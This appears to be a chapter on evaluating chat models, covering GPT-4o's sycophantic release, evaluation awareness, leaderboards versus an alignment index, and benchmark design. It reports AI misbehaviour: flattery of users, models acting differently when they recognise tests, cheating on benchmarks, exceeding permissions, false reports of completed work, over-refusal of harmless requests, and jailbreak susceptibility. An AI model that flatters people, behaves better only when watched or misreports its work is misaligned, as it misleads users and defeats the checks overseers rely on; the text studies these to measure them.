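The update to GPT-4o combined several changes that had each looked beneficial. One was a new training reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy (excessive eagerness to please).

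Before release, the new model did well on most offline tests, including tests of its behaviour. OpenAI also gave it to a small number of users and compared their ratings, preferences and usage with those of people who had the old version. Users seemed to like the new model. Some of the company's expert testers thought it "felt" slightly off, though they were more concerned about its tone than about sycophancy. None of the tests OpenAI used to approve releases measured sycophancy. The company decided that the users' response outweighed the testers' doubts.

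OpenAI completed the release on 25 April. The model flattered people, encouraged their anger, confirmed their doubts and urged them towards impulsive actions. In response, OpenAI changed the system prompt on Sunday 27 April and began restoring the previous version of the model on Monday.

The user trial was weaker evidence than it seemed because OpenAI had used ratings from ChatGPT users to help train the update, which made it likely to get good ratings from them in the trial. An independent check would have needed a different measure, such as whether people still thought the advice was good a week later. OpenAI admitted in its first statement, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

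The episode shows that a model can please users and pass a wide range of tests while getting worse at something its developer explicitly cares about. OpenAI's rules for its models discourage sycophancy. Unlike the version of Llama 4 that Meta tuned for Arena's voters, this model reached ordinary users, so the harm went beyond a misleading leaderboard.

Defenders of user testing can fairly reply that OpenAI lacked one important test. A sycophancy test might have caught the problem, and the other results would still have been just as useful. OpenAI also noticed the problem within two days, partly by watching early use, so larger or longer trials might have caught it too. The testers' doubts look more impressive in hindsight. OpenAI doesn't report how often its testers have felt uneasy about models that turned out to be fine, and a company that delayed a release whenever testers felt uneasy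 might delay many good models.

OpenAI decided to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to treat problems such as deception and unreliability as reasons to stop a launch, even when user trials look good. It also promised to give more weight to expert testers. These changes make another sycophantic release less likely, but a sycophancy test won't detect other kinds of bad behaviour that users like.

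### Following one behaviour across generations

An average can hide a similar decline even when a benchmark tests the behaviour. In a 2026 study of emotional support conversations, Huang and colleagues followed 49 models from eight families over 24 months and scored nine behaviours from 1 to 10. One was advice restraint, which means knowing when a person wants to be heard rather than given a solution.

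Between GPT-4.1 and GPT-5, the score for advice restraint fell by 2.44 points, while the average of all nine behaviours fell by 0.32. The other eight scores therefore fell by an average of about 0.06. A developer who looked only at the overall average would have seen a small drop and probably ignored it.

When GPT-5 was told to listen instead of solving the problem, its score rose by 3.46 points and passed the score GPT-4.1 had achieved without that instruction. The newer model's default behaviour had changed, but it could still hold back from offering solutions when asked. Whether that change makes it less well aligned depends on the user, since someone who wants practical help would find too much restraint just as frustrating.

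The size of the drop is uncertain because a language model played the person seeking support and other models graded the conversations. When the researchers used models from three other families to play the user, the drop was smaller, between 1.38 and 2.22 points. All of these results are also limited by the study's grading, which agreed only loosely with people's ratings of real support conversations.

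The wider results fit Ren and colleagues' distinction between capability and safety. Newer generations generally did better on restraint, but larger models and models that reasoned for longer did not. In a direct test on 11 models, turning reasoning on or off made no clear difference. Developers therefore can't count on improving restraint just by making a model larger or having it reason for longer.

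Other evidence from 2026 is more encouraging. Newer generations of models did better on Arena's Alignment Index. Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* reports that calibration, robustness and safety have generally improved, although some aspects of reliability have improved more slowly than capability. For example, most agents now handle technical failures well, but some still give noticeably different results when the user rephrases an instruction. Individual releases can also get worse, as GPT-6.2 did at reporting known obstacles.

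### Models that recognise a test

Higher scores in newer models may also partly reflect a greater ability to recognise tests, known as evaluation awareness, rather than better alignment. The speaker in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk published by the AI safety organisation FAR.AI, recalls first seeing this awareness arise spontaneously in Claude 3.7 Sonnet. In perhaps 1 or 2% of cases, the model wrote in its reasoning that it might be in a test of whether it would abandon its main goal. The signs were much stronger in OpenAI's o3.

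OpenAI uses the term "metagaming" for reasoning about how a task is graded, rewarded or supervised, whether in tests or in real use. In o3 and newer models, this reasoning became more common during some training meant only to improve capabilities, and it appeared in games as well as in tests of alignment and capability. Models can also mention it less as training continues, so a developer who finds few such remarks in a model's reasoning can't conclude that the model is unaware of being tested.

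*Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026) reports that awareness of being tested has already affected the results of alignment evaluations. This awareness could distort trends in scores. Suppose an old model breaks a rule in 10% of tasks and never recognises a test. A new model also breaks the rule in 10% of ordinary tasks, but it recognises 60% of tests and always follows the rule in those, so its failure rate in testing is only 4%. The developer would announce that failures had fallen by more than half, although the failure rate in ordinary use had not changed.

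Awareness of being tested can also make a model look worse than it is. In late 2026, OpenAI compared how models responded to warnings in tests and in similar cases from real use. Models with high rates of metagaming followed the warnings more often in real use, although the researchers had expected better behavior in tests. Their experiments suggest that the difference depends partly on how a model interprets the test's purpose. For instance, a model might treat a warning in an artificial task as part of a puzzle it is supposed to solve.

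OpenAI also found that models with better test scores tended to behave better in real use. So the test was useful for comparing models, even though it poorly predicted how often they would actually ignore a warning. But the comparison may be less reliable when one model reasons about tests far more than another. In the invented figures below, the test ranks A and B correctly against each other but puts C first when it should be last.

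| Model | Reasons about tests | Respects warnings in the test | Respects warnings in real use |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | often | 60% | 90% |
| B | often | 70% | 95% |
| C | rarely | 80% | 80% |

OpenAI's summary gives no figures for the size of the gap or the strength of the relationship, so it is hard to judge how often such a reversal would happen. The finding also concerns only warnings, and a model could easily respond differently to a test of flattery or lying, where it may be clearer which behaviour the tester wants.

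More realistic tests should help reduce errors in either direction. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, OpenAI researchers tested new models on replayed conversations from real use. The models suspected a test about as often in these replays as in real use, which was not true of traditional evaluations. The researchers then used the replays to predict how often a new model would misbehave after release.

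They looked most closely at kinds of misbehaviour whose frequency had changed by a factor of at least 1.5, since developers most need to know about these changes. The predictions were closer to the actual rates than the previous model's failure rate was in 8 of 11 cases, and closer than estimates from a set of deliberately challenging prompts in all 4 cases. This is promising, but a method no better than a coin toss would win at least 8 of 11 comparisons about 11% of the time.

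### The same models on two leaderboards

Arena's Alignment Index avoids much of this problem because it uses sessions in which people gave agents real work. Arena also runs the best-known ranking by users' votes, so readers can compare the same models' positions on both. The votes for the week in October when the index appeared come from *Arena 公布新一轮 AI 大模型周榜* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology news site ITHome, and the later votes come from ITHome's *AI 大模型周榜* (2026).

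| Model | Text votes, 5–11 October | Text votes, 23–29 November | Alignment Index, 8 October |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 1st (1,525 ± 9) | 2nd (1,520 ± 5) | not one of the three leaders Arena named |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2nd (1,507 ± 8) | 5th (1,507 ± 6) | among the highest |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | outside the top ten | outside the top ten | among the highest |
| Grok 4.7 | outside the top ten | outside the top ten | among the highest |

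The votes indicate that people like the answers of Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Opus 5.5. The index indicates that Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol and Grok 4.7 are among the models least likely to exceed their permissions or make false claims about their work. Someone who used the votes to measure alignment would have overlooked GPT-6.1 Sol and Grok 4.7. Claude Opus 5.5 did well on both, so a model can be popular and still behave well.

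Gemini 4 Argon's absence from the table is not evidence that it is poorly aligned. Google had announced it only eight days before the index appeared, so Arena may not have had enough sessions to include it. If it was among the 27 models, it could have ranked just behind the three that Arena named.

The tasks differ too. Most people who vote on text are judging an answer to a question, while the index covers agents that can change files and run programs. GPT-6.1 Sol was outside the top ten for text in October but eighth for coding and fourth for web development, so its users may have different needs. Claude Fable 5.2 was eighth for text in late November but first for web development.

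Reasoning settings make the comparison less exact. The text scores for Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Opus 5.5 are for their "high" setting, but Claude Opus 5.5 led Arena's agent ranking in October at its "max" setting. Arena's summary of the index lists the models without their settings. A model that reasons for longer may check its work more carefully or find more ways around a restriction, so a result at one setting may not hold at another.

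Another alignment test could also lead to a different conclusion. The cheating rate on CheatBench was 11% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 78% for Grok, which supports the index's result for Claude but may contradict its result for Grok.

These differences in behaviour are large compared with those in popularity at the top of the text leaderboard. In the last week of November, only 26 points separated first place from tenth. Voters who picked a winner between the two would choose the higher-ranked model about 54% of the time. A buyer could therefore choose the best-behaved model in the top ten, and people would like its answers almost as much as those of the first-place model.

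## Choosing a set of benchmarks for a purpose

A buyer who wants a model that is both popular and well behaved needs at least two benchmarks, and many available benchmarks have serious faults. Published quality criteria can help rule some out.

### What the published criteria tell a user

*BetterBench* (Reuel, Hardy and colleagues, 2024) lists 46 criteria for a good benchmark, based on the research literature and interviews with more than 20 policymakers, developers and researchers. At least two reviewers scored each of 24 benchmarks. They gave a benchmark 15 points for meeting a criterion fully, 10 for meeting it partly, 5 for mentioning it without meeting it, and 0 for ignoring it.

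Implementation, which covers working code and repeatable results, was the weakest stage, averaging 6.1. Design averaged 10.7, documentation 10.1 and maintenance 9.7. Seventeen of the benchmarks had no easy-to-run script for reproducing their published results, and another four had scripts that reproduced only some of the results. MMLU had the lowest overall score, 5.5, and GPQA scored 11.0, yet developers often reported results on both without mentioning this difference.

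In BetterBench, Reuel and colleagues score benchmarks on 46 equally weighted criteria, so a status badge on the code counts as much as a definition of what the benchmark measures. They did not assess construct validity, because that would take experts in each field, and they warn that a benchmark's good score doesn't show that it suits a particular use.

Bean and colleagues concentrate on validity. Only 53.4% of the 445 benchmarks in their review came with evidence that they measured what they claimed to. Their eight recommendations are mainly for people who build benchmarks, but users can apply the same checklist to existing ones. From the two lists, these points matter most when choosing a chat benchmark:

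- The makers define the quality they are testing and explain how to interpret a score.
- The prompts represent the whole task. AIME, a mathematics exam, forbids calculators and therefore uses convenient numbers, so a good score doesn't show that a model can handle awkward ones.
- A strict answer format doesn't make a model fail for an unrelated reason.
- The makers have checked any automatic grader against people.
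- The code works with the models in question, whether hosted or local.
- The scores have margins of error.
- Some of the prompts are hidden, or there is another way to detect contamination.
- Someone still maintains the benchmark and corrects mistakes.

Code comments and a description of the files matter mainly to people who build or modify a benchmark. A script that reproduces the original results is essential for comparing a new model with published scores, but less important if the evaluator reruns every model. Bean and colleagues also recommend analyzing errors, which a user can do on a small scale. Reading 50 failed responses takes an afternoon and shows whether the models failed at the skill being tested or only put the answer in the wrong place.

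### The four approaches side by side

| | Users' votes | Fixed prompts with a model grader | Suites with checkable answers | Tests for unwanted behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness | high: visitors ask whatever they like | medium: natural requests, but often too much coding | medium: many subjects, but few open-ended requests | low: each test covers only certain failures |
| Granularity | medium: rankings by type of prompt, with wide margins in small categories | medium: a verdict on every prompt, but single verdicts are unreliable | high: results for each subject and question | high: results for each type of failure |
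| Reproducibility | low: voters and prompts change | medium: fixed prompts, but the grader may disappear | high: a program applies the same rule every time | high for fixed prompts, low for automated audits and real sessions |
| Cost | free to read, but slow for a new model | low: about $5 to $20 per model at 2024 prices | cheap to grade, but a large suite can cost thousands to run | low for single prompts, high for long tasks that people check |
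| Resistance to gaming | medium: new prompts, but style wins votes | low: developers can train on the prompts and the grader's taste | low if the answers are public, higher if the questions change | medium: prompts can stay hidden, but models may recognise a test |
| Relevance to alignment | limited: voters miss false claims | limited: graders reward style | limited: mostly capability, apart from following instructions | high, but only for the failures tested |

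A set of benchmarks works best when the benchmarks have different weaknesses. Adding AlpacaEval to Arena-Hard provides easier prompts, but the scores all still depend on a model grader's preferences. IFEval would help more with this weakness because its scoring does not depend on style.

*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes two checks from psychology that can help in choosing benchmarks. Tests that measure the same quality should give similar results (convergent validity), and tests that measure different qualities should agree less closely (discriminant validity). If two honesty tests each correlate with a mathematics test as strongly as they do with each other, they may both be measuring general capability.

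### Keeping some benchmarks unseen

A team that checks the same benchmarks after every change will gradually choose whatever raises those scores, even if it never trains on the prompts. The team can find out how much this has happened by setting aside other benchmarks until development ends.

In *Tülu 3*, Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024) used this method for a family of open chat models from the Allen Institute for AI. They developed the models on 12 benchmarks and kept another seven unseen. Most skills had at least one benchmark of each kind. For instruction following, they developed the models on IFEval, which has 25 kinds of instruction, and wrote a new test, IFEval-OOD, with 52 others. One of the new instructions is to start each word with the next letter of the alphabet.

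| Comparison | Development benchmark | Unseen benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| 8B model without → with synthetic training data written for invented personas | IFEval: 53.6 → 72.8 | IFEval-OOD: 18.0 → 17.6 |
| 8B model before → after preference training | MATH: 31.5 → 42.0 | DeepMind Mathematics: 32.3 → 33.0 |
| Llama 3.1 70B → Tülu 3 70B | AlpacaEval 2: 33.4 → 49.8 | HREF: 45.6 → 42.3 |

The first row is the clearest evidence of overfitting, because the data raised IFEval scores by 19 points but did not improve performance on new kinds of instruction. The mathematics result is partly due to answer formatting. The models had learned to write answers in LaTeX, a typesetting format that MATH often requires, and kept using it on the unseen test, where it interfered with their reasoning and with the program that extracted the answers.

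The third row is harder to interpret. HREF compares responses on 11 kinds of task, so its mix of requests differs from AlpacaEval's. Its usual grader, Llama 3.1 70B, is also one of the two models being compared and may have favoured its own responses.

On average, each stage of training improved or maintained scores on the unseen tests, so most of the team's decisions seem to have been sound. But Lambert and colleagues had no unseen safety test, so they could not check the models' safety scores in this way.

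The institute used the idea again in later projects. For *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), researchers looked at only 200 of the 1,319 GSM8K questions while they chose training data. The other 1,119 could show whether a choice suited only the first 200, but not whether the skill carried over to different kinds of problem. For *Olmo 3* (2025), they used the RULER suite while developing the models' handling of long documents and saved another suite, HELMET, for the final versions. GPQA and AGIEval, which had been unseen tests for Tülu 3, were by then part of the regular suite for chat models. Once a team has used a benchmark's results to make decisions, it needs a new unseen test.

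### Choosing between two versions during training

Suppose a team has changed its training data and must decide within a day whether to continue with version A or B. It needs a test that takes little time and compute and can detect small differences, but it doesn't need scores that outsiders can compare.

The main test is 1,000 recent prompts from the team's own users, or WildBench's 1,024 tasks if the team has no users yet. The grader is an open model whose files the team has saved. It compares A's responses directly with B's, without a third model as a baseline, and grades each pair in both orders. Staff judge 200 of the same pairs to check whether the grader favours one version. With 1,000 prompts, the win rate has a margin of error of about 3 percentage points. If B's true win rate is 54.4%, the team has an 80% chance of getting a statistically significant result.

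To catch losses elsewhere, the team adds IFEval, short tests of mathematics, coding and knowledge, and a few hundred harmful and harmless requests. It collects several responses to each IFEval prompt, as *No Second Run* (2026) did, which used four per IFEval prompt and 32 per AIME problem. In *Olmo 3*, scores from identical runs had a standard deviation of 0.88 points on IFEval, 1.24 on AlpacaEval and 0.22 on MMLU. If the team's models vary as much, averaging four IFEval runs for each model gives a 95% margin of error of about 1.2 points on the difference between A and B.

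Suppose B wins 55% of the comparisons but scores 81% on IFEval, compared with A's 84%. Random variation between runs is unlikely to explain a 3-point loss, but the loss could be specific to IFEval's 541 prompts, so the team writes 1,000 new prompts with instructions that code can check. If B does as well as A on these, the team continues with B.

It can then claim that its grader prefers B's responses on requests like those its users make, and that it found no large loss in the other skills it tested. A few hundred safety prompts are too few to show that B is safer.

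Even this much testing takes a lot of computing if the team repeats it for every small change. *Olmo 3* reports that evaluation took 10 to 20% of the computing budget during development of the training method for its 7B model. A sensible compromise is to run a short set daily and the full set only on serious candidates.

### Showing that a preference-training method is better

A researcher with a new method has to show that the method caused the improvement. She trains two different base models, each with the new method and with DPO, using the same data and a similar amount of computing. She also repeats each training run with different random seeds, because chance affects training as well as testing. In *Olmo 3*, two runs of one training stage that differed only in their seed scored more than a point apart in mathematics.

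Suppose three DPO runs from one base model score 41, 44 and 45% on Arena-Hard v2.0, and three runs with the new method score 47, 48 and 52%. The averages differ by 5.7 points. The 95% margin, calculated from the variation between runs, is 5.4 points, so the difference is barely significant. Testing more prompts on a single pair of runs could not have measured this variation.

Her set has four parts:

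- the 750 prompts of Arena-Hard v2.0, with the style correction
- checkable tests of knowledge, mathematics and instruction following, with about 2,000 prompts for each skill where such large sets exist
- harmful requests, together with XSTest's harmless ones
- one unseen benchmark for each quality she wants to make a claim about, which she runs once, after fixing the method

Two grader models from different developers judge the chat responses. Neither should be the model that supplied the training preferences, because a method can then score well by training a model to match its grader's preferences. People also judge 400 pairs of responses.

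The safety tests are essential because preference training can make a model easier to jailbreak. Tülu 3 8B's score on Do-Anything-Now, a set of prompts designed to make a model break its rules, fell from 88.3 to 69.7 after preference training.

If the results hold for both base models, the researcher can say that people and two independent graders prefer the new method's responses to DPO's, and that she detected no loss on the other tests. To say that the method improves honesty or safety, she needs gains on unseen tests of those qualities. She would need gains across several of them to claim that it improves "alignment" in general.

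### Comparing two generations for alignment

An institute that must judge whether a new generation of chat models is better aligned than the last should list the behaviours that matter before it sees any scores. The list might include false reports about completed work, actions taken without permission, help with harmful requests, flattery, and refusal of harmless requests.

Each behaviour needs its own test, and both generations must answer the same prompts under the same conditions. Hidden prompts suit tests of harmful requests, while replayed real conversations suit tests of false reports and flattery. The institute also runs artificial versions of these situations. If the new model improves only in the artificial versions, it may have recognised them as tests. Automated audits can find failures missing from the list.

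To have an 80% chance of detecting that a failure has fallen from 2% of conversations to 1%, the institute needs about 2,300 conversations per generation. To detect a fall from 0.5% to 0.25% with the same probability, it needs about 9,400.

A model grader reads every conversation, using a separate rubric for each behaviour. Suppose 2% of 2,300 conversations contain a false report, and the grader catches 80% of these and wrongly flags 1% of the honest conversations. It will flag about 60 conversations, which staff can read in ten hours. It will also miss about nine false reports, which a random check would rarely find.

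The institute can measure how many failures the grader misses by giving it 100 known failures from each generation, collected from audits and past incidents. This check matters because a more capable model's failures may be harder to detect. Suppose both generations fail in 2% of conversations, but the grader catches 80% of the old one's failures and 60% of the new one's. After staff remove the false alarms, the measured rates will be 1.6% and 1.2%, a drop of a quarter even though the true failure rate is the same.

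Suppose that, after correction, false reports fall from 2% to 1%, actions without permission stay at 0.5%, and refusals of harmless requests rise from 3% to 6%. The institute can then say that the new generation misreports its work about half as often in situations like these but refuses more harmless requests. With only 2,300 conversations per generation, it can't rule out a substantial change in actions without permission. Whether the new generation is "better aligned" overall depends on how much false reports matter compared with unnecessary refusals, and the institute should make that judgement explicit rather than average the results.

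### Adding prompts from one's own users

One objection to all three sets is that no fixed selection suits every deployment. When Diddee and colleagues searched existing benchmarks for questions on broad topics such as law, a model grader judged 89% of the top 20 results at least partly relevant. For concrete uses such as tips for winter gardening, the figure was 56%.

An organisation can fill the gap with its own users' requests. A travel company might do it like this:

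1. Take recent conversations that its privacy rules allow it to use, and remove personal details.
2. Sort a random sample by type of request and record how common each type is.
3. Select prompts from each type, with extra ones for requests that are rare but serious.
4. Include the earlier turns of each conversation and let the tested model write the next response. Later turns are of little use, because in them the user is reacting to the old model.
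5. Have experienced staff write a short rubric for each prompt.
6. Use half of the prompts during development and keep the other half unseen.

If bookings make up 70% of requests, itineraries 29% and emergencies abroad 1%, a random sample of 400 would contain about four emergencies. The company instead selects 200 bookings, 100 itineraries and 100 emergencies. Suppose the model passes 90%, 80% and 60% of them respectively. Its plain pass rate is 80%, but weighting each type by its real share gives

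0.70 × 90 + 0.29 × 80 + 0.01 × 60 = 86.8%

The weighted figure estimates how often users get an acceptable response. The company should report the 60% for emergencies separately, because emergencies hardly affect the weighted figure.

The company still needs a public benchmark to compare its results with others'. It also has to replace some of its prompts regularly and rerun the old model on the new ones. Even then, its records contain only what people thought worth asking the current model, so they omit customers who gave up after a bad answer and requests that a better model would attract.
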